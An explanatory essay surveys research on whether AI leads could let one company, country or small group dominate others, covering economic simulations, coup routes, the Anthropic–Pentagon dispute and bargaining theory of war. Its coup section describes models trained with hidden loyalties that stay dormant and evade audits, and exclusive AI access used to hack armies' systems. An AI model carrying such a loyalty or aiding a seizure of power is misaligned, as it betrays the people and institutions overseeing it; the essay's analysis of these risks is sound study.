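Ajeya Cotra's *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) describes how such a gap could leave a country at the mercy of one company. Cotra works at METR but wrote the essay in June, before METR's report. She starts from the premise that people increasingly need AI to defend themselves against AI. Software developers already use it to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Auditors may need it to catch automated fraud, and police may need it to stop drones that can hunt down anyone anywhere.

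While several companies have about equally capable models, a government can use one company's model to guard against another's. Cotra thinks that if one company is a few months ahead when AI matches human AI researchers, there is a good chance it would soon have systems vastly stronger than everyone else's. Neither ordinary institutions nor rival AI could then defend against those systems. If that company were Anthropic, people might have to "rely entirely on *Claude*" for protection from Claude.

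The company could abuse this position by selling the police and the armed forces a model loyal to the company's own chief executive, or by keeping its best AI to itself and using it to develop weapons that threaten the US military. One of the remedies Cotra considers is keeping companies level with one another.

Her argument depends on a fast takeoff, as she says, and each route has its own difficulty. Armies usually take years to adopt new systems, so they might not depend on the leader's newest model within a few months, although a frightened enough government might hurry. Secret weapons have to be built somewhere, and the state could notice and still send in the police. One reader of the essay thought the government was much more likely to partly or fully nationalise the companies, which would put the dangerous lead in the hands of a president instead of a chief executive.

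### Simulating a decisive economic advantage

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, examines whether an early lead would grow or shrink. By a decisive economic advantage he means a lead that keeps widening by itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. He models two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, and the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in the hardware they have to run it. Three feedback loops can widen these gaps:

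- **Research:** better AI speeds up the improvement of AI.
- **Deployment:** wide use produces experience that improves the AI, which encourages wider use.
- **Hardware:** AI raises income, which pays for more chips and data centres, which allow still more use.

The equation for the research loop is simple. If *x* is the gap in quality and *z* is the gap in use, then

yearly change in *x* = φ + λ*x* + β*z*

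Here φ is the leader's initial head start, which fades after a set time, and β is how much experience of use improves the technology. Most of the results depend on λ. If λ is positive, the gap reinforces itself. If it is negative, imitation narrows the gap, though a strong enough feedback loop from deployment or hardware can still keep the lead growing.

Nobody knows the right values, so Sytsma drew 4,000 sets at random from wide ranges. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and followed each case for 20 years. He counted how often the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's, which requires growing about 26 percentage points faster every year.

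Between 39 and 62 per cent of the runs reached that hundredfold gap, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. In about 20 per cent, the two blocs converged. In the rest, the gap kept widening, but so slowly that the leader was only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years. A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed how often the blocs converged. Even with a three-month head start, 39 to 46 per cent of the runs ended in a hundredfold gap.

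These shares depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew λ from between −0.30 and 0.50, which gave about five runs in eight a self-reinforcing research loop from the start. Of the roughly 2,500 runs with such a loop, 1,942 reached a hundredfold gap, or nearly four-fifths. Of the other 1,500 or so, only 82 did, or about 5 per cent. Eighty of these relied on the hardware loop, and only two on deployment alone, because growing use soon runs into a shortage of hardware.

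Lasting dominance therefore depends on whether the research loop advances the leader faster than rivals can imitate it, which the simulation takes as an input. The upper limit for λ is also a guess. Sytsma started from an estimate that automation would make software progress about four times as fast. He then assumed, for simplicity, that half of software progress matters and that a quarter of the speed-up survives imitation.

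In a shorter article summarising the work, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma reports that the hundredfold gap took a median of about 10 years to appear with the research loop and about 14.5 years without it. The fastest cases took three years. These periods are much longer than the months that worry Cotra, though a gap in income would probably appear well after a gap in capability.

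Sytsma also let the follower adopt policies against the leader once the leader was five times as rich. "Denial" combines tight controls on advanced chips with limits on the leader's supply chains and construction. "Containment" means keeping the leader's AI out of other markets through measures such as technical standards and purchasing rules. The table shows the share of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevented within the 20 years.

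| Policy, begun at a fivefold gap | With the research loop | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Acting earlier worked better. Against the research loop, strong denial prevented about 25 per cent of hundredfold gaps if the follower began early, twice as many as if it waited until the gap was fivefold. Sytsma concludes that weak measures taken early beat strong ones taken late. Against the research loop, though, even strong measures taken early usually failed.

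The model covers income but not military power, and a country a hundred times poorer than its rival could still have nuclear weapons. The model has no third parties, so neither the leader nor the follower can gain allies. Sytsma also assumes that AI can do all human work and stays under its owners' control.

### Could one country outgrow everyone else?

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) explores how a country might come to dominate the world through economic growth alone. If two economies grow at the same rate, their relative sizes stay the same. But once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to build more AI and robot workers, which produce more output. Its growth rate may then rise with its size. If so, the largest economy would grow fastest, and its share of world output would approach 100 per cent. Davidson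 acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth so much.

Trade changes the calculation, because countries that trade freely grow more or less as one unit. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if all the other countries traded freely with one another, they would outgrow it. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing the rest. Davidson thinks the leader in AI could reach that share. If the American economy grew eightfold relative to the rest, as he reckons Britain's did in the industrial revolution, its share would be about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

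A bloc that left its other partners behind would set a precedent for its own members to do the same to each other. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can then leave the other 25, and partners who foresee this may refuse to form the bloc. Davidson does not find this objection strong, because a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and a government can stop its own regions from breaking away.

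Davidson takes imitation much more seriously. Instead of repeating the leader's discoveries, followers can send spies, hack into laboratories, take apart a robot they have bought or distil any model they can query. Sometimes a hint is enough. Davidson writes that OpenAI's announcement of its o1 reasoning model, together with a single graph, made similar systems much easier to build.

Ordinary business would also spread the technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. German workers might use a superhuman American system to learn how to build advanced robots with the machines they already have, and Germany would then have those robots. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid many of its own companies' most profitable sales.

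Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to block imitation. He thinks an American-led bloc that extended today's chip controls against authoritarian states would be the most likely to try. A small group that had seized a government might also try.

A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that leaks and spying would largely stop once AI did the research, because no human would know the important secrets and no human spy could join an all-AI workforce. Companies are already guarding their methods more closely. McCandlish defended the cuts to METR's report partly by saying that the details might give others "a roadmap" to go faster. Anthropic also plans to make its models harder to steal by the time AI lets it do two years' work in one. Cotra believes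 AI already speeds Anthropic up that much.

The commenter may well be right about secrets that stay inside a laboratory. But a company can hardly sell its AI worldwide while hiding what the AI can do. If it stops sales to prevent copying, it loses much of the income that was supposed to make its country dominant.

### One company and a few months

A single company would find it even harder to outgrow the world, and Davidson illustrates why with an example. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, such as factories and machines. Suppose a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of it and has nine months before a rival catches up. If its robots and factories can double their own number every month, it ends with $512 trillion, more than everyone else combined, but with less than $2 trillion if they double once a year.

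Davidson originally expected doubling times of about a year soon after AI reached human level, so he thought the company would probably not succeed. He is now less sure, because a company that had already gone through a software intelligence explosion might design much faster machines.

He also suggests a way to make a temporary lead permanent. Only about a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that claimed most of the rest while it was ahead would stay ahead even after others had matched its technology. That would require a far larger presence in space than any country has today, and rivals who saw the attempt coming would have good reason to interfere.

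### Hardware, harder problems and weapons

Even a leader that nobody could copy would have to wait for new chip factories and data centres. Sytsma cites estimates of 2.5 to 6.5 years to build a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years to build a data centre. Unless AI made construction much faster, a lead of a few months would end long before the new capacity was ready. But slow construction also protects whoever starts with the most hardware. A Chinese company three months behind an American one, with far fewer chips, might go through a slower acceleration than the American company did, and the gap between them would grow.

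Research may also get harder as the easy improvements run out. In the training contest that METR studied, people spent most of their time on ideas that failed. At Anthropic, METR found no sign of a bottleneck serious enough to stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times and has no confidence in the answer. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes one possible result of human-level AI in which bottlenecks "bite hard" and competitors soon catch up.

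*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that neither the United States nor China would automatically gain dominance by building human-level AI. The country that built it would still have to turn it into wealth, military power and influence at an acceptable cost, and might not succeed at all of these.

The delay would vary by weapon. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science the most, because researchers there can make progress by reasoning and simulation. It predicts smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. A missile defence good enough to undo nuclear deterrence surely belongs with the slow fields. AI might produce an excellent design in a week, but someone would still have to test it in flight, manufacture thousands of interceptors and put them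 in place. A rival might have an equally good design three months later, before either side had the interceptors.

A company or state with a short lead could extend it through cyberattacks, which require no new factories. It could break into a rival's data centres and corrupt its training runs, turning a three-month delay into a year.

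## Do several developers protect a country against a seizure of power?

Someone with the best AI could also use it to seize power in their own country. Having several independent developers would make this harder for a company, which would have to act in secret, but would do much less to stop a government that can give orders to all of them.

### Why rulers have needed other people

A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs soldiers to arrest opponents, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running, and all of them can refuse. Coup plotters don't need the whole army. Hadshar notes in her profile for 80,000 Hours that a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading other forces not to intervene. But even those plotters depended on thousands of armed people deciding to stay in barracks. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies.

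If AI systems did the fighting and the paperwork, a ruler would need to persuade far fewer people, and a strike would achieve little. Governments also have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people work more and pay more tax. That reason would disappear if AI companies paid most of the taxes. A second developer would not restore it, because workers lose their bargaining power no matter how many companies sell the AI that replaces them.

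Elections might still be held. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future in which voters grow richer and elect whoever offers them the most, while a few people decide foreign policy and investment.

Armies still consist mostly of people. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, and the ten that the GAO examined perform tasks such as identifying targets and processing surveillance. Tools like these help soldiers more than they replace them. But the Pentagon announced in January that it would become an "AI-first" force, and in September it announced a new command for autonomous weapons.

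### Three routes to a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help a small group take over a state: AI that is openly loyal to one person, AI with a hidden loyalty, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

A government could openly have its military AI trained to obey the head of state even when an order is illegal. A developer could refuse to build such a system, but the ruler needs only one willing supplier and is more likely to find one among five companies than among two. Having several suppliers helps more if the army already uses AI from all of them and each trained its AI differently, because some of the systems might then refuse to take part in a coup.

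An AI system with a hidden loyalty might behave as its buyers expect while working for someone else. Hadshar thinks this may become possible as AI improves. A company's chief executive could have the loyalty trained into one model, which would then pass it on to the successors it helped train. Eventually the army and the ministries might all use models that serve the same person.

Competition helps most against this route. As the Apex story illustrated, outsiders may need models of similar strength to find such a loyalty, so Forethought thinks a single project could probably hide one more easily. A competitor would also benefit from exposing one.

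A competitor can usually test only the public version of a rival's model, and the army may have a different one. A secret loyalty built into a model might not show up in any test if it stays dormant until the coup. Auditors would need the model's parameters and training records to look for it properly, and no company has to give those to its competitors. Two companies might also each make their models loyal to their own chief executive. Neither executive could then count on controlling all of the state's AI, though the two might fight over it.

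**Exclusive access.** If only a few people can use the strongest AI, they might not need to corrupt anyone else's. They could use it to develop secret weapons, as Cotra fears, but also to plan a coup or to hack into the army's AI systems and disable them or take them over. A company with competitors loses sales if it keeps its best model to itself, but a single project wouldn't face that pressure. An equally capable second developer could also help the army find and fix flaws in its systems before anyone exploits them.

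This protection weakens if all the companies use their best models internally for months before selling them. It fails if a government gets restricted versions of every company's models and nobody else does.

### What happened when one supplier refused

In 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed over whether a supplier may limit what the military does with its AI. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic refused to remove restrictions meant to prevent the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which keeps its products out of defence work, including work by contractors.

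The courts disagreed about this. In August a federal court in California struck down a parallel action as unlawful retaliation. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation, which was made under a different law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what the company does, not why. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes evidence that Anthropic's model Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that the company had objected to a possible military operation as a breach of its terms of use.

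The court accepted a model's capacity to refuse as grounds for removing it, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that AI will refuse to help with a coup. The Pentagon's concern was also reasonable, because soldiers could die if a model stopped cooperating during an operation. A company that can veto military operations also has a lot of power that nobody voted to give it.

The Pentagon could also turn to other suppliers. On 31 August it added Grok and ChatGPT to an AI portal that already had Google's Gemini, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. People had long expected the additions, so the dispute may not have caused them. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) cites lawsuit records showing that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates".

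Competition among developers need not erode every limit on how their models are used. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts forbid using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If every supplier insists on the same limit, a buyer cannot avoid it by switching. But a contract protects people only if someone discovers the breach and can act on it, whereas a model trained to refuse such requests can do so immediately.

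Anthropic lost its defence work but not its business with the rest of government. The company says about 500 federal, state and local organisations use Claude, according to Business Today, and a new discount agreement in October covers all three branches of the federal government. A company with many customers loses less by refusing one of them. The full appeals court may also reconsider the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. On 18 November, the administration asked the court not to reconsider.

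Even so, one government has influence over all of these companies at once. In October the Pentagon issued standard contract language to enforce White House rules that language models must be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026), a supplier that refuses to correct a breach can lose its contract. Whoever decides what counts as neutral could therefore put the same pressure on every supplier. The rules are also useful, because companies that resell someone else's model may have to disclose the hidden instructions and filters they add. They don't formally cover national security systems, though the White House encourages agencies to apply them there.

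For similar reasons, Hadshar warns that closer government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

### One Western project or several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* considers how centralising AGI development would affect the concentration of power, model theft and racing, and finds that the effect on the concentration of power is the clearest.

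Merging the projects would remove the competitors best able to expose abuses. People outside the project would also get worse AI, since a project with no rivals has little reason to sell its best models quickly or cheaply. The project would probably grow closer to the government, because a president can be much more involved in one project than in five. Closer supervision would make it a less independent centre of power.

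The effect on model theft is less clear. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could have the government's best protection. But spies would want its models more, and might attack earlier and harder. A very large project might also have more staff and buildings to protect than several small projects combined. Forethought thinks centralising would do more to protect models from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have an even stronger motive.

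Merging Western companies into a single project would reduce racing between them, though teams within the project might still compete. Regulation could also restrain several companies without merging them. The effect on the race with China could go either way. Pooling all Western computing power might give the United States a longer lead and more time to pause for safety work. But China might centralise too, or try to slow the American project by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. American leaders who had created the project to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause.

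Forethought's best guess, in what it calls a rough research note, is that centralising AI development is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. It is more confident that nobody should be sure centralising would be good. It also thinks that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects.

Whether several developers are preferable to a single project depends heavily on how dangerous one thinks AI itself is. Forethought's researchers put the chance of catastrophe from AI pursuing the wrong goals below 10 per cent. Someone who puts it at 50 per cent might accept a much greater risk of dictatorship if a single project could take more care. Forethought also admits that a single project might be the only one secure enough, or that governments might fail to regulate several companies well.

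Forethought argues that if AI earns more than twice what it costs to train, a second project can split the revenue with the first and still cover its costs. It is replying to people who think the debate over having several developers is pointless because rising costs will force the companies to merge anyway. The argument gives a reason to expect at least two projects, but it doesn't give a reason to expect as many as five.

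### Could one project have checks built in?

A single project would not have to be an unchecked monopoly. It could be limited to training models, testing their safety and sharing them with many private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell access. Lawmakers could forbid the project to earn money, buy advertising, invest in the media or lobby politicians, and require it to publish what its models can do.

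Forethought objects that these checks would be policies, which the project could abandon without going out of business. A company with competitors loses customers if it stops selling good models, but a monopoly could stop sharing its models without losing anything it needs. Forethought has not seen a design that convincingly stops a project from ignoring its checks once the project is powerful enough.

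The GAO's review gives a small example of how such checks can weaken without being abolished. The Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI are in a memo and are not binding. Officials on four of the ten projects said their requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches staff about the principles had permission to hire ten people but had filled three of the posts by February, and KJZZ reports that the Pentagon is unlikely to fill the rest. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so these gaps may close.

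Separate companies are a stronger check than rules inside one project, though not a permanent one, since a government can merge companies or take them over. The owners would notice and could go to court, and the public would probably hear about it, whereas a project's managers might drop an internal rule without any outsider finding out.

### Collusion and common flaws

Developers protect the public from one another only while they remain rivals. Three companies could agree to divide the government's business and keep quiet about each other's abuses, and they might not need to discuss it. If each has put a hidden loyalty into its own models, none will want a public inquiry into the practice.

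Plotters would find a deal like this hard to trust. Whichever company came out strongest could turn on its partners afterwards, and any of them could win the government's gratitude by exposing the rest. Staff might also leak the deal. But these obstacles weaken as the number of companies or employees falls, and automation reduces the number of employees even if the number of companies stays the same.

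Several developers can also fail together without planning to. Buying from several companies protects a country only against faults that the companies don't share, and developers use similar training methods and much of the same data. Some also train on the outputs of others' models. If a common method makes AI too obedient to whoever is in charge, an army that buys from five suppliers will get five models with the same weakness. A rival's model might then approve an order that it should have flagged.

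### Whose values shape the future?

If a small group took control permanently, its values would shape everything that came after. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* tries to estimate how many people should hold power if the aim is the best possible future. It assumes that those in power would differ from one another as much as a random sample of the world's population.

One of its models asks who will use the resources of distant space. Most people probably don't care much about remote galaxies, so anyone who does could acquire them cheaply. A few "bodhisattvas" would use them for what is truly best, while a few "rivals" would want them for something incompatible. The share of the possible value that humanity achieves is

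*B* / (*B* + *R*)

where *B* is the number of bodhisattvas among the powerful and *R* is the number of rivals. If nobody of either kind has power, the share is zero.

Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. With 10 powerholders, there will almost certainly be neither, and the expected share is about 0.1 per cent. It rises to 9 per cent with 1,000 powerholders and 43 per cent with 10,000, then levels off at 50 per cent because additional powerholders are as likely to be rivals as bodhisattvas.

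Another benefit is that people can jointly fund goods that everybody values a little. Suppose each person values a dollar spent on such a good at a fraction *m* of a dollar spent on their own projects. If *N* people agree to give a dollar each, each gains the equivalent of *m* × *N* dollars, so the deal is worthwhile once *N* reaches 1/*m*, or 1,000 people if *m* is a thousandth. Powerholders who disagree may also think more carefully about their values than a dictator surrounded by flatterers, though the first ten to a hundred people provide most of that benefit.

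More powerholders also bring more conflict and a greater chance that one of them is willing to destroy everything. Forethought guesses that between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million would do so. It thinks it rather unlikely that a single person could cause such destruction, but if one could, adding powerholders to the model of distant space would stop helping at around 10,000. Overall, it suggests that the ideal number is between 10,000 and a million.

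These numbers rest on guesses about how common very good and very bad people are. A group that seized power together would be much more alike than random strangers, so the model probably makes small groups look better than they are. It also leaves out fairness and the likelihood that people who seize power are worse than average. Forethought thinks the ideal number is probably higher than the model suggests.

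Some people doubt that diversity matters so much. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* discusses the view that people who think long and well enough about ethics will reach the same conclusions and want to act on them. If so, even a world dictator could have a good chance of creating an excellent future. A surprising number of people who read early drafts of the paper believed this. But the dictator would have to want to find out what is right, and nobody could remove a dictator who didn't.

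On these estimates, five AI companies are hardly better than one if their chief executives make all the decisions. A single project that truly answered to hundreds of millions of voters would represent far more values than five companies that answered to nobody. Having several developers helps preserve a range of values mainly by making it harder for a small group to take power from everyone else.

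## Does equal power make attack less tempting in theory?

Equal power does not in itself make attack less tempting. Political scientists model the run-up to a war as bargaining. In their models, a state has reason to attack if it could win more than it now has, or if it expects to be much weaker soon. Two equally powerful states can be in that position, and a strong state and a weak one may not be. The premise that equals deter one another, a large part of the case for balance, therefore holds only under certain conditions.

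### Parity or preponderance

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether parity, a roughly equal distribution of power, is more peaceful than preponderance, in which one side is clearly stronger. The balance-of-power school favours parity. *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell, 1996) quotes Arnold Wolfers, a member of this school, who thought that a balance restraining every nation was better for peace in the long run than the dominance "even of those deemed peace-loving at the time". Wolfers was writing about states, but his reasoning would also count against an AI monopoly held by a company that everyone trusted. Quincy Wright expected a world of only two states to be very unstable unless they were nearly equal in power or had a border that was hard to cross.

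A. F. K. Organski argued that equal power makes attack more tempting. A much stronger state can get what it wants without fighting, he reasoned, and "the weaker side would be plainly foolish to attempt battle for what it wants". Power-transition theory, which grew out of his work, adds that the danger is greatest when a rising state approaches the strength of the dominant one. The dominant state has arranged the world to suit itself, and the rising state wants to change that arrangement and is now strong enough to try. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) applies this to the United States and China. In the theory, national power depends on population, economy and political capacity, and AI could change how fast each of these grows.

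According to the textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War*, one of the two schools advises governments to keep level with their rivals, while the other advises them to stay dominant and make concessions to rising powers. Statistical tests have not settled which theory is right, because the same data can support either one depending on how a researcher pairs up the countries.

### Powell's bargaining model

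Powell tried to settle the argument with game theory. In his model, two states share something worth 1, which could be territory or, more broadly, the benefits of the international order. They take turns proposing a new division. The state that receives an offer can accept it, reject it and make its own, or attack. The winner of a war gets everything, but both sides suffer losses from the fighting.

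A state gains by attacking only if

*p* − *c* > *q*

where *p* is its chance of winning, *c* is its cost of fighting and *q* is the share it already has. The table shows four cases in which war costs each side 0.1.

| Chances of winning (A–B) | Present shares (A–B) | What A and B expect from war | Who gains by fighting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50–50 | 0.4 and 0.4 | Nobody |
| 80–20 | 80–20 | 0.7 and 0.1 | Nobody |
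| 80–20 | 50–50 | 0.7 and 0.1 | A |
| 50–50 | 80–20 | 0.4 and 0.4 | B |

An equal split of power is stable if the benefits are also split equally, but an 80–20 split of power is just as stable if the benefits are split 80–20. The danger comes from a mismatch between power and benefits. In the last row, which is the case that worries power-transition theorists, B has become as powerful as A but still gets only a fifth of the benefits, so parity makes attack tempting for B.

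Even then, the two sides need not fight. When A has an 80 per cent chance of winning but only half the benefits, B can offer it 0.7 of the benefits, as much as A expects from war. B then keeps 0.3, more than the 0.1 it expects from fighting. If both sides know all the numbers, they always reach a deal like this, however unequal they are.

Wars happen in this model only because of uncertainty. Suppose B knows only that A's cost of fighting is between 0 and 0.2. An offer of 0.8 would satisfy A whatever its cost. But if every cost in that range is equally likely, B does better on average by offering 0.75 and accepting a one-in-four chance that A attacks.

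Powell also works out a case with much wider uncertainty, in which each side's cost could be anything from 0 to 1. The probability of war is then

|*p* − *q*| − |*p* − *q*|²

until the gap between power and shares reaches one half, after which it stays at a quarter. The formula gives 21 per cent for both mismatched rows in the table and zero for both matched ones. The exact percentages depend on his assumptions about costs. His main result, that war is least likely when the division of benefits mirrors the division of power, holds much more generally, as long as neither state enjoys taking risks.

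Each of the older schools noticed only part of how unequal power affects bargaining between states. Organski was right that a weaker state is more likely to accept any given demand, but a stronger state also demands more. Wolfers and his colleagues stressed these larger demands and paid less attention to the weaker side's readiness to give in.

James Fearon reached a different result with a model in which one state seizes something and the other must accept the loss or fight. He found that the distribution of power made no difference to the chance of war. Powell's model better fits a long negotiation over AI, in which both sides can make offers, while Fearon's may better fit a secret breakthrough that one side reveals only when it is complete.

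Powell's model also has only two states, so it cannot be used to test a common argument for having more than two great powers, which is that several states of similar strength can form more coalitions against anyone who tries to dominate them.

### A side that expects to decline

The 1996 model keeps the distribution of power fixed, but an AI race could change it quickly. A state that expects to become weaker than its rival may start a preventive war before that happens. The rival would usually prefer to avoid war by promising the declining state a good share for years to come. But once the rival is stronger, nothing stops it from breaking the promise, and the declining state knows this. Powell analyses this commitment problem in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

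Suppose A and B are equals today, but A's chance of winning a war will fall to 0.2 from the next round on. War still reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. To keep the peace, B offers A the whole prize for this round. The discount factor δ is how much A values a benefit in the next round compared with the same benefit now.

- If A fights now, it expects 0.4 in every round, which is worth 0.4 / (1 − δ) in total.
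- If A accepts the offer, it gets 1 now and 0.1 in every later round, which is worth 1 + 0.1δ / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both payoffs by 1 − δ shows that A prefers war if 0.4 > 1 − 0.9δ, which means δ is more than two-thirds. If a round is a year, A attacks unless it discounts next year's benefits by at least a third, and most governments surely care more about next year than that. So A attacks even though the two are equally powerful and B has offered it everything it could.

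The example assumes that a war settles the dispute for good and that its cost recurs in every round, as if fighting had permanently destroyed part of the prize. It also assumes that A later gets only what it could expect from war. Powell instead assumes that A, the declining side, keeps whatever both sides save by not fighting, so A would get 0.3 in each later round and would attack only if δ were above six-sevenths. For A to attack on his assumptions, the shift in power (here 0.3) must also be larger than the combined cost of war (here 0.2). If war cost each side 0.15 instead of 0.1, attacking would not be worthwhile for A, however patient it was.

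The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. If the same decline took ten rounds and B gave A the whole prize until the decline was complete, A would need a discount factor above 0.96 to prefer war, even on the harsher assumption about its later share. A rising state can compensate a slowly declining one for a long time, but it has hardly any time to do so if the balance tips within months.

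The theory's weakest assumption is that war settles everything. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the theory does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. An attack on an AI programme might solve very little, because the victim could rebuild its data centres and would have more reason to hurry. That reduces what the attacker gains, though the attacker might strike again.

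### Equals with a reason to strike first

Equally powerful rivals may also attack because striking first gives an advantage. Suppose A and B have equal power and equal shares, but whoever attacks first wins 65 per cent of the time. If war costs each side 0.1, each expects 0.55 from attacking first. Together that makes 1.1, but there is only 1 to divide, so no division can give both sides as much as they expect from attacking first. Powell treats this as another commitment problem, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike.

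Cyberattacks could give an advantage to whoever strikes first if they disable the systems the victim needs to respond. Two countries with equally good AI might then have more reason to fear each other than if their AI were worse but their defences stronger.

Powell also considers bargaining over things that are themselves sources of power, such as the Golan Heights in the 1967 war. Conceding them makes the other side stronger, so it can demand more later. This need not cause war if each concession shifts power only a little, but it can if a single concession shifts it enough. AI chips may be a modern example. A few thousand more chips would normally do little to change the balance of power between the United States and China. But if they let China automate its AI research months earlier, the United States might quickly regret selling them.

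### Hidden investment and mistaken attacks

In the example, A knew that it would decline. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a state chooses to make and its rivals may not notice. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, peace prevails, because they can threaten a preventive war and deter the state from arming.

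If a state can hide the investment, it may hope to finish before anyone notices and present its new strength as a fait accompli. Its rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence of the investment. Debs and Monteiro use their theory to explain the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003.

They also find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that are not arming. A likely reason is that the threat of an effective war deters most of the countries that would otherwise have armed, so the suspicious signs that remain come mostly from innocent ones.

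Rough arithmetic, much simpler than their model, shows how little evidence an attacker might need. Suppose an attacker loses 0.1 by attacking but avoids a loss of 0.3 if its rival really has a secret project. Ignoring retaliation, it gains on average by attacking once it thinks such a project is more than one-third likely. An attacker who followed that rule could be wrong almost two times in three. If it loses only 0.03 by attacking, as it might with a deniable cyberattack, any suspicion above 10 per cent is enough.

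More information does not always calm things down. Powell describes how Britain became surer in 1939 that it could not satisfy Hitler. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he did not see "any way of accommodating him" if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. If inspectors found that a rival was about to gain a decisive lead in AI, the discovery might have the same effect, unless there was still time to stop the project by agreement.

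### Sabotage as deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose deterrence based on the threat of preventive attack. They expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI, and they call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can retaliate and destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, however, the threat is to attack a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

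The threatened attacks start with covert sabotage and escalate through open cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja think these threats are credible today because frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and because most AI companies have lax security. They want states to discuss in advance which projects would provoke an attack, and to let each other verify what their data centres are doing. The clearest trigger they propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves.

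MAIM does not require states to be equal in AI. A country with no frontier model can still hack into a data centre or bomb it, so even a state far behind could stop a monopoly from forming. But states must be able to see what their rivals are doing. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, MAIM depends on AI development being visible enough for threats to deter it, and not so hidden that rivals attack on suspicion.

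Jason Ross Arnold thinks this is a poor bet. His essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) points out that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. In January 2025, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials. It had needed much less hardware than its American equivalents. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service and sabotage it needlessly, or it might overlook a new kind of model and act too late. Spying is also ambiguous, because an agent sent to check on a rival's progress can steal the rival's work.

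Evidence from inside AI companies supports Arnold. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could give only a wide range for how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A foreign intelligence agency would have much less access, yet it would have to judge when even the last human researchers no longer made a difference to the research.

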